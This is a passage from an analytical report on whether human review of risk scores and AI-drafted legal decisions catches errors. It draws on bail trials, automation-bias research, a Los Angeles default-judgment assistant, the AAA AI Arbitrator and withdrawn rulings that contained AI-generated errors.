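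They then compared the judges with a machine-learning model of their own. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants, releasing people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a risk of 48 per cent. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest.

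Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions instead of predicting crime, and it did better than the judges. This is probably because it learned how judges usually weigh a case and left out the variation from one case to the next, which would mean that much of that variation was noise.

Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and found that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Results improved when a model took over the decisions where those mistakes occurred. Whether they improved when it took over every decision depended on how one weighs unnecessary jailing against crimes by people on release. The findings therefore support replacing some of the judges' decisions, a weaker conclusion than the simulated gains suggest.

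Other research on judges also finds inconsistency. Asylum judges decide randomly assigned cases very differently from one another. In a bail experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a simple rule with two factors best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants, although judges say they weigh many factors.

Not every score will beat a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a model they had built for research. When another group tested a score that courts use, the judge did better.

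### The Dane County trial

That score is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. It uses nine factors about age, charges and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from one to six, and flags a raised risk of violence. A formula then turns these results into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the choice was between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases people who sign a promise to return to court.

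*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised field trial of such a score. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but the judge received it only if the case number was even. The judge also had information that the score lacked. In all cases this included a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes the defence lawyer added details about the person's job and family.

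The main published analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,891 cases and reports how often the judge's decision agreed with the score.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was milder than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

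Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who had the score followed it 70 per cent of the time. The figure in the table is nearer 75 per cent, and 70 per cent is how often judges agreed with a recommendation they had never seen. Most of the agreement therefore came from judges reaching the same result independently. Seeing the score raised the rate of agreement by only about six percentage points.

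It is harder to establish whether those six points improved the decisions, because court records show only one of the two mistakes a judge can make. They show when someone released on a signature commits a crime, but they can't show when someone required to pay cash would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Random assignment solves this problem. Because chance decided which cases came with a score, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which the records show to be correct, or unnecessary cash bail. If the share of cases with a correct release is one point higher in the group with scores, the share with unnecessary bail must be one point lower.

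In Imai and colleagues' paper, 494 of the 943 defendants whose judges were not shown the score (52.4 per cent) got a signature bond and committed no recorded new crime. When judges were shown the score, 503 of 948 did (53.1 per cent), so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 points. Mistaken releases fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In the published version, which uses slightly updated data, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found no significant change in either kind of mistake. Where the score changed the judge's mind, the changes for the better and for the worse seem to have roughly cancelled out, though a trial of this size could have missed a small benefit.

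The score alone decided no defendant's case, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in every case and could calculate the best and worst results consistent with the missing outcomes. Even under the assumptions most favourable to the score, following it would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. The researchers also tried many ways of weighing unnecessary bail against mistaken release, and none clearly favoured the score. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary demand for bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from 2024 that received the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge.

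Human review worked as a safeguard in Dane County because the judge rejected many recommendations that were too harsh. But the judge avoided unnecessary bail about as well without seeing the software's score, so the county gained no measurable benefit from using it.

These 1,891 cases were only about 40 per cent of those in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full results. The score affected judges' decisions. Among people rated five out of six for risk of a new crime, for example, judges gave signature bonds to 45 per cent when they could see the rating and 58 per cent when they could not. But 28 per cent of defendants in the group with scores went on to commit a new crime, against 27 per cent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed court dates,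 days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the score was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high ratings missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The second is that bail itself seems to have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave well under cash bail and badly without it, and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the judge decided. If that is right, even perfect advice about bail could have prevented little crime. The trial is good evidence that this score did not help this court, but it cannot show how judges would use a more accurate score for a decision that has more effect on the outcome.

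### Whose overrides improve decisions?

In 2003, Virginia gave its judges a risk score for sentencing, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often overrode the score and that its influence shrank over time. A defendant's age, marital status and employment helped predict when a judge would depart from the advice, and all were linked to lighter sentences. Race also predicted departures, but with longer sentences for Black defendants.

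Not all of these overrides are mistakes. The Virginia score predicts reoffending, but a sentence must also reflect how much blame someone deserves. A judge who gives a parent a lighter sentence so they can keep their job may be showing mercy and accepting a slightly higher risk of reoffending. No similar reason justifies giving Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same score. Judges' freedom to override the score allowed both kinds of decision, and counting overrides doesn't distinguish between them.

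Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found some judges whose overrides improve on the algorithm. To learn what set these judges apart, they searched case reports for details the algorithm did not use, including homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances. These details helped to explain the decisions of the more successful judges, who were much less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more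 likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does not predict misconduct particularly well. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, the first group was using U and the second was reacting to something close to ε. The study covered only 62 judges, so the pattern is suggestive. If it holds, a court might improve its overrides by telling judges which details have predicted misconduct.

A 2019 laboratory study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen produced nearly the reverse of the Dane County result. Participants who received a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but much less accurately than the score alone. The score reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants its effect differed by race.

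The information available to the reviewers may explain much of the contrast. Participants in experiments of this kind usually see the same facts as the algorithm, so they have no U to contribute. The Dane County judge had a police account and sometimes a lawyer's. A weak score is also easier to improve on than a strong one. Reviewers may also need feedback on their predictions. In one well-known experiment, ordinary people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score, but the researchers told them after each answer whether they were right. People did considerably worse in later studies without this feedback.

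### Do people defer too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that it is one reason human oversight fails. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. These policies assume that people can do this, but he found that most of the evidence suggests they cannot.

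The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) reaches a similar view. The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, is the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper describes twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. Two concern the technology:

- The system will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for.
- It will hand unusual cases to a person.

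Seven concern the way people and systems work together:

- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- Reviewers have real authority to disagree.
- A person and a machine together work better than either alone.
- Reviewers have the practical means to override.
- Explanations of the system's output improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a defective system.

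The last three concern the reviewers themselves:

- They know what to do.
- They are able to do it.
- Their intentions fit the role.

Dana's case shows the trouble with the assumption about unusual cases, since nothing marked it as exceptional.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In the Basque Country, judges and police use a score that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that many had too little training to interpret it, and that some followed it uncritically. It also describes an experiment with 27 radiologists, whose accuracy fell significantly when an AI gave them a wrong reading of a mammogram.

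Frequent agreement with a tool is poor evidence of automation bias unless we know what people would have decided on their own. The Dane County judge agreed with the PSA in 70 per cent of cases without seeing it. Yet the EDPS treats police in Durham, England, as a classic case of automation bias because they frequently followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of over-reliance among judges. Three of the main studies report frequent overrides, and in Virginia the influence of the advice declined over time, whereas growing dependence would have increased it. They think this should ease lawyers' fears about automation bias, though they want longer studies. But frequent overrides don't show that judges correct errors, since a judge may reject a third of all recommendations and still accept most of the wrong ones.

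Suppose a score is right in 70 out of 100 cases, and each case has only two possible decisions. The table compares three imaginary judges.

| Judge | Overrides | Errors corrected | New errors made | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Overrides 30 cases at random | 30 | 9 | 21 | 42 |
| Overrides 30 cases, with good information | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

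The second and third judges override equally often, but one makes the results worse and the other improves them. The second judge overrides 21 good recommendations and accepts 21 bad ones. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overrides improve the results only when more than half of them are right. This becomes harder as the software improves. If the software is right in 95 cases out of 100, a judge who overrides ten of the 100 can at best break even, because only five contain an error.

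The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly measuring different failures. Too much deference leaves the machine's errors in place, while poor overrides add new ones. Green reports both. In London, police officers checking live facial recognition matches believed them three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores supported release, and these departures were often harsher for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's finding that judges override frequently is compatible with this. It is evidence against the claim that judges always defer, but it does not show that they catch the machine's errors.

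The difference between police and judges may come from the conditions in which they decide. An officer looking at a computer's match has little other information and perhaps only seconds to decide. A judge has a file and lawyers on both sides, and is used to making such decisions without a score. If so, a judge who starts from a finished AI draft is probably less protected against the machine's errors than one who receives a score.

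Even judges who often override recommendations may be influenced by them in less visible ways. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and ordinary people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without noticing. A judge might therefore reject the recommendation and still think less about what the defendant deserves. This could matter more than simple obedience if human review is supposed to supply discretion and mercy.

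### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Green thinks that ineffective oversight is harmful because it makes poor software look acceptable. An agency can praise the algorithm when things go well and blame the official who used it when they go wrong. His example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The suppliers and the police chief blamed careless detectives, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green also sees a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence.

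In 1983 the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and then ask the same people to check the machine. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

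Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify it in a written report and get approval from the public or an elected body. The agency would first have to show that the algorithm is suitable at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the algorithm can handle most of the decision, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

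The agency would also have to show that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests testing the arrangement first on ordinary people, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who will use it. After the launch, the agency would keep monitoring overrides, for example for racial differences. These tests could also identify better ways of working. In one promising method, reviewers write down a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. This would also leave a record of what they would have done without the software, which the Durham example lacks.

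The EDPS is more hopeful about improving oversight. Drawing on other researchers' work, it says reviewers need a means of intervening, the relevant information, the authority to disagree and intentions that fit the role. It adds that they need enough time and an employer who will not punish them for overrides. It also cites an experiment on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, which shows how hard it can be to meet the condition about intentions. Those who received recommendations were no more likely to follow a fair system than an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests first. The EDPS's conditions are sensible, but an agency could meet all of them and still have reviewers who cannot tell good recommendations from bad, which only Green's test would reveal.

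One objection to Green is that he asks more of the software than of the judges it would assist. Judges do not have to prove that they predict well before they decide on bail, and Kleinberg and colleagues' results suggest that many would fail such a test. Keeping an untested human process until the new one has passed a test is a reasonable precaution if the existing process works tolerably, but it is harder to defend if that process jails many people unnecessarily. Fairness seems to require testing both, as the Dane County trial did by comparing cases with and without the score.

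That trial tested the effect of the advice on real decisions, which a laboratory experiment cannot do, and by Green's standard the score failed because it brought no measurable improvement. But the summary of the final results did not appear until January 2024, more than six years after the first cases entered the trial. A simple points score may change little in that time, whereas a developer could replace a language model several times.

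## What happens when a machine drafts the decision and a human signs it?

A finished draft gives a judge a result, an account of the facts, a list of the issues and an argument connecting them, so the judge has to decide only whether to sign. This is a different task from using a risk score, which still leaves the judge to work out what to do with the defendant. The difference is important because many bad decisions go wrong early, when someone chooses which facts matter and what question the case raises.

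Suppose a language model drafts the letter refusing Dana's allowance. The draft says that the limit is €200 a week, that Dana received €600 in one week, and that the agency must therefore refuse. The first two statements are true, and the third follows if "earn" in the rule means "receive". An officer who checks every sentence against the file will find nothing to correct. The file also shows that Dana's usual wage is €150 and that there was a gap in her pay just before the €600 arrived. These facts would help her, but the draft omits them. To notice them, the officer has to read the file as if there were no draft, which takes most of the time the draft was supposed to save.

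A reviewer can catch a wrong sum or an invented case in a draft by looking it up, which takes a minute or two, but can find an omission only by going through the material the draft leaves out. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, seems to have had this in mind when she warned of "hidden dependencies" that shape the answer before a judge has reasoned her way to it, as reported in The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice*. Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks make a related point in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026). They think the debate about AI and judges' discretion has neglected judges' more basic capacity to register the salient facts of a case.

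These are worries rather than measured effects. The best measurements come from a court in Los Angeles, for a tool that does slightly less than draft the whole ruling.

### Four minutes a case

When a person sued for a debt doesn't respond, an American court can give the creditor a default ruling, which orders payment without a trial. In Los Angeles many of these creditors are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lender and then sue. Defendants respond in only 6 per cent of the county's debt collection cases, so usually nobody points out flaws in the claim. California law therefore requires debt buyers to prove certain things even when nobody opposes them, and court staff have to check more than a dozen requirements. Staff receive as many as 30,000 requests a year, which leaves about four minutes for each, or less than five seconds a page for an average file of about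 55 pages.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 default rulings from this court. They wrote guidelines with its judges and attorneys, had three law students apply them to each case, and took the majority view on each requirement as the right answer. The audit found that:

- the court should have refused 4 per cent of the requests outright, for example because the claim was too old or nobody had shown who now owned the debt;
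- it should have reduced the sum in 10 per cent, because the creditor was asking for more than it had originally claimed;
- 32 per cent contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct first.

If the court receives 30,000 requests a year, 4 per cent means 1,200 people are ordered to pay on claims that should have failed. The researchers drew about half the sample from cases with a request for a default ruling, without selecting for the outcome. The court had granted all 92 of these requests, although six had a defect serious enough to justify refusal. No AI was involved. Staff were reviewing papers that creditors had prepared, and approval had become almost automatic.

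### An assistant that finds its quotations first

The researchers then built a tool to help the staff. It takes each requirement separately and works in this order:

1. Software converts the scanned file to text and selects the four or ten pages that seem most relevant to the requirement.
2. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables it needs to decide the point.
3. An ordinary program searches the file for each quotation. It substitutes the exact words of the document for the model's copy, and discards anything it cannot find.
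4. The model receives only the surviving quotations and writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.
5. The reviewer sees the recommendation beside the quotations, can open the page each one came from, and records a decision.

Many other tools write the answer together with its citations, or write it first and look for sources afterwards. Here, the search in the third step prevents the model from citing a quotation that isn't in the file. The model can still miss the right page or draw the wrong conclusion from a real quotation, so the reviewer needs to check for both errors.

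To find out whether reviewers do that work, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. Each student reviewed 12 cases, spending at most ten minutes on each. A randomly chosen group saw the assistant's recommendations, while the others had only the same files and checklist. The table shows how often each group was right and the assistant's own score.

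| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved and claim in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt proved | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership proved | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration present | 97% | 98% | 99% |
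| Request no larger than the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On average, the assistant raised the students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to 94 per cent, and cut the time they spent on each requirement by 25.9 per cent, which saved about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half per case. For individual requirements, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant only for the first three rows. The researchers also ran the assistant on the same files with the defendants' names changed to suggest different races and genders, and its accuracy barely changed.

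The result is nearly the reverse of the one in Dane County, where the judge improved on the score but gained nothing measurable from seeing it. In Los Angeles, the software clearly helped the students, but it is less clear that the students improved on the software. Students with the assistant were about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the last requirement, they did slightly worse than if they had accepted every recommendation.

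The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But across the range of requirements, they accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that the unaided students had judged correctly. Automation bias does harm in these cases, because the reviewer would have been right without the machine.

The figures for the debtor's address show why overall accuracy can mislead. Accuracy rose by seven points with the assistant, but students using it caught 12 of the 19 defects and students without it caught 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy improved because students with the assistant wrongly rejected about nine properly proved addresses, compared with about 25 for unaided students. For this item, the change benefited creditors but not debtors.

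Debtors did gain on other points. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 requests for too much money, compared with 11 without it, and nine of 11 defects serious enough for refusal, compared with eight. These numbers are small, and the number of separate cases is smaller still because some came up more than once. Much of the remaining improvement again came from approving valid claims that unaided students had rejected. Los Angeles court staff hardly ever reject anything, so part of the benefit in the trial came from correcting a mistake that they rarely make. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant might catch more defects in the real court for the same reason, because staff there miss more of them, but only a trial in the court can confirm this.

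The unaided students caught eight of the 11 most serious defects, whereas the court had caught none of the six in its random sample. The students had an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and up to ten minutes per case instead of four. They also knew they were in a study and wrongly rejected many claims, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a checklist and six more minutes might protect debtors more than the assistant does. This would also cost more, since six extra minutes on 30,000 cases adds 3,000 hours of staff time a year.

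The trial lasted four hours, so it could not show what happens after several months with a tool that is usually right. The students were also new to the work and may not behave like attorneys who have seen hundreds of files. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court. All seven requirements could be settled from the file, and none concerned whether enforcing the debt would be unjust, so the trial tested fact-checking rather than judgement.

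### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) goes further than Los Angeles, because its software drafts the whole decision. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the AAA launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes, after training it on more than 1,500 annotated awards (arbitrators' decisions). The parties make their cases in writing, without a hearing, which excludes disputes that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

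The steps below combine the account in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* with the fuller one in National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

| Step | What the software does | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Describes the exhibits and legal sources and summarises the claims | The parties, who can edit the text |
| Appointment | Chooses a human arbitrator from the AAA's list | The parties, who can object |
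| Case summary | Sets out the positions, the key issues and a timeline | The parties, who send comments to the arbitrator |
| Issues | Summarises the key issues in more detail | The arbitrator, who edits them and confirms the structure |
| Analysis | Works through each issue | The arbitrator, who gives the software feedback |
| Draft award | Writes a proposed award with reasons | The arbitrator, who revises, signs and issues it |

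This design is better than a single signature at the end because the arbitrator can change the list of issues, and the parties can comment, before the software starts its analysis. The parties know the facts best and have a motive to find mistakes. If Dana's claim went through this process, she could say at the summary stage that the €600 was four weeks' pay.

The parties then have no further role, and they see only the final award, not the analysis or the draft. Dana could get her explanation into the summary and never learn that the software had treated it as irrelevant, unless the award mentioned it. Everything after the summary depends on the arbitrator, and no step in the published sequence has the arbitrator form a view before reading the software's analysis.

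The AAA describes the human arbitrator's role in two ways. According to its website, a human always decides the case, and the software is mainly a tool for analysis and summary. Under its rules, however, the parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator make "a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises (American Arbitration Association rule R-2). The rules match the steps in the table more closely.

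Outsiders cannot yet tell how well the arbitrators perform this review. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI Arbitrator had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The AAA advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, based on early testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gives another AAA estimate, in which a case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a saving of 40 to 50 per cent. None of these figures concerns the quality of the awards.

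Careful review of the draft matters more when the signer is an arbitrator than when it is a judge, because courts rarely correct an arbitration award afterwards. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that American courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that an invented citation alone would overturn an award.

### Rulings that judges signed and took back

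Review has already failed in some courts. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings within days of each other. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company pointed out that the ruling contained quotations that were not in the cases it cited and misstated the outcomes of some of them. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law, and the state's lawyers asked him to explain.

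The two judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. Neals's intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy. Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help with the draft. Both judges said the ruling had gone out before their usual checks were complete. If so, the errors got through because the review had not taken place, rather than because a reviewer missed them. Yet each ruling went out in the judge's name and looked the same as one the judge had checked.

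In Georgia, a judge signed an order that relied on two cases that do not exist, and the error stood until an appeal. A woman had asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not given her proper notice of it, and the order denied her request. Her husband's lawyer appears to have prepared the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in American courts. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals, which suspected that the lawyer had used AI, vacated the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. Judges were signing other people's drafts long before language models existed, and they have usually relied on the opposing side to object to errors.

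Other professionals also sign text drafted by machines. *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes an English case about whether to take three children into care. A social worker acting as an expert witness used an AI tool to help draft her original report. She said she had reviewed, amended and verified all of its content. Two of her later reports contained remarks from the tool, including one recommending a version of the text because it was more likely to withstand cross-examination. She later said the tool had written all of one report from her notes. The judge gave her evidence little weight.

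We can't estimate from these cases how often review fails. They came to light because the errors were easy to spot, such as a citation that leads nowhere or a chatbot's comment left in the text, and because an opponent was reading closely. After a Canadian court set aside an award for over-reliance on AI, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how anyone could detect such reliance without hallucinations. A draft that cites real cases but leaves out an awkward fact would probably have passed unnoticed in all of these courts. In Los Angeles, where 94 per cent of debtors never respond, there may be no opponent to find even the obvious errors.

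### One judge and a thousand decisions

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the English judge who suggested automating largely mechanical decisions, worries much less about invented citations than about the quantity of drafts. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) calls the usual argument from hallucinations "entirely flawed", because a lawyer who lets false material go out under their own name deserves the blame, wherever it came from. His first rule is that a human must check everything AI produces for use in the legal process. But he later predicts that if a judge receives 1,000 decisions from a machine, economic and time pressures will inevitably lead the judge to approve them.

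He does not say how long the judge would have, and the warning depends on that. I assume a 40-hour week and 1,600 working hours a year, all spent on review.

| Time available for 1,000 drafts | Minutes per draft |
|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 2.4 |
| Four weeks (160 hours) | 9.6 |
| Twelve weeks (480 hours) | 28.8 |
| One year (1,600 hours) | 96 |

A judge can read about two pages in 2.4 minutes, which may be enough for the draft but leaves no time for the file. The students who audited the Los Angeles rulings needed 14.1 minutes per case, with a checklist and no opposing argument. At that speed, 1,000 cases take 235 hours, or nearly six working weeks. If both sides have submitted evidence and the judge needs two hours per case to test the reasoning, 1,000 cases take 2,000 hours, or more than a year. "Inevitably" is therefore too strong if 1,000 simple cases arrive over a year, but about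 right if 1,000 contested cases arrive in a week.

A court could give its judges enough time to check each draft, but it would lose much of the benefit it wanted from the software. A machine's draft saves a judge time only if checking it takes less time than deciding the case would have. The saving can be real when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a payment date somewhere in 55 pages. When confirming the answer means thinking the case through, the judge can save little time except by checking less.

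*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the time it takes to review one item properly, and C is the time the reviewers have. A judge with 2,400 minutes a week who needs 14.1 minutes per case can properly review 170 cases. If 1,000 arrive, either 830 get no proper review or each gets about a sixth of the time it needs.

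Naito also calculates that if the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. By the same formula, the Los Angeles assistant, which cut reviewing time by a quarter, would postpone it by a little over one year. The growth rate is an assumption, and Naito presents the formula as a hypothesis. But AI does seem to be increasing the number of cases as well as the number of drafts. Vos reports that people are already bringing more claims because language models help with the writing, and Worledge and colleagues expect debt buyers to do the same.

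Some evidence from outside AI suggests that hurried reviewers approve more. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, which are on average less valid. The Los Angeles court, which had four minutes a case and approved all 92, fits the same pattern. Both support Vos's prediction better than the research on risk scores does, since the judges in those studies often rejected recommendations but also had a hearing to consider them.

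Volume also blurs the distinction judges rely on when they explain their use of AI. Senior UK judges said in a position statement in autumn 2026 that AI is there to support their decisions, not to replace them (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026)). Vos says he finds no problem in this area harder than where to draw the line between a decision a machine makes and one it assists, since software gives its "assistance" far faster than a judge can check it. Even with the same software and the same judge, a signed decision could fall on either side of the line depending on whether the judge had two minutes or ninety to check the draft.

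### Losing the ability to notice

Giving reviewers more time would not be enough if they no longer knew what to look for. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, raised this problem in a speech in November 2026. Junior lawyers learn by reading 50 cases and gradually sensing which ones matter, or by having a more experienced colleague criticise their notes in detail, but firms now give this work to AI. Judges who stop researching, analysing and writing will also lose their critical faculties, he said. Courts could end up requiring a human to check every AI-written ruling while removing the training people need to check it (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*).

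Sales thinks the danger increases as the software improves. The more reliable it seems, the more readily people accept its answers, and the human in the loop may gradually become a rubber stamp, according to *AI искове, AI съдия*, a Bulgarian report of his speech. He worries less that the software will give wrong answers than that people will lose "the ability to know whether it has got the answer wrong" (*AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice*, Legal Cheek, 2026). Bainbridge similarly warned in 1983 that the first people to monitor an automated system rely on skills they learned by doing the job themselves, and that later generations cannot be expected to have them.

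His remedy is to train some lawyers without AI, so that they have to research, draft and reason for themselves. He expects the profession to need fewer people but to spend more on each person who will supervise the machines, and he thinks the same may apply to judges. A reader of Legal Cheek objected that this would hold juniors back, arguing that assessing an AI's answer takes the same judgement as assessing a result from any other research tool.

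Sales made a prediction without offering measurements. The Los Angeles trial gives the objector some support, because students who had never done the work caught most of the assistant's mistakes after 80 minutes of training. Checking a quotation against a requirement therefore does not seem to take years of experience. But those students had a checklist of what to look for. Sales is concerned with the lawyer who senses that something is missing even when it is not on any list, and Dana needs an officer with that ability. To see whether the ability is fading, a court could ask its judges to decide a few cases each year without AI and compare the results over time.

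### Which designs does the evidence favour?

The best-supported choice is to show reviewers the evidence for each statement and let them open the page it came from. A simple explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, as it did for the clinicians choosing antidepressants, but earlier studies that Worledge and colleagues review suggest that people are less likely to accept a model's mistakes when they can check the evidence themselves. Worledge and colleagues also cite a study in which 206 law students analysed legal complaints. AI highlighting in the original text cut the time by 30 per cent with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. These findings favour Stuttgart's OLGA, which links each fact to the file, over a polished draft with no links.

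Software can also remove the errors that are easiest to detect before a person sees the draft. A program that looks up every citation and quotation, as the Los Angeles assistant does within a case file, would have caught the invented cases in Georgia and the false quotations in New Jersey. After his own mistake, Wingate instead had a second clerk review each draft with printed copies of the cited cases attached. Either method can catch false statements, but neither would find an omission such as Dana's missing wage history.

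The evidence suggests that reviewers need separate questions and enough time to catch omissions. A reviewer who has to answer seven questions cannot dispose of a case with one signature, and the questions stay the same whatever the draft leaves out. The trial did not measure the checklist's effect, because both groups of students had it, but their results without AI are encouraging. A court could also work backwards from Naito's formula by measuring how long a careful review takes and then giving each judge only as many drafts as fit into the working week.

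The parties could also do more to catch errors. Opposing lawyers found the errors in both federal rulings, and judges in England already send some draft rulings to the lawyers so that they can correct slips. The AAA could similarly show the parties its draft awards. Losing parties would try to reargue the case, so the arbitrator would have to limit comments to factual mistakes and points the draft had ignored. This review would not help people who never respond.

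Reviewers could also write down a provisional answer before they see the draft, a method Green found promising for recommendations. Neither the Los Angeles trial nor the AAA's process includes this step, and for a full ruling it would use up much of the time saved. As a quicker compromise, the judge could write only a list of issues before opening the draft, then compare it with the draft's list. In Dana's case, an officer who had written "why is this week so different from the others?" would at least notice that the draft did not include an explanation.

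## What can testing, proof and audit establish?

Verification can find a fault once that a reviewer checking drafts one at a time would have to find again in every file. Testers can try a benefits system before launch, mathematicians can prove properties of it that hold for every possible claim, and auditors can estimate its error rate from a few hundred decisions. Each method compares the system with a standard that somebody has to supply.

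### Law written as code

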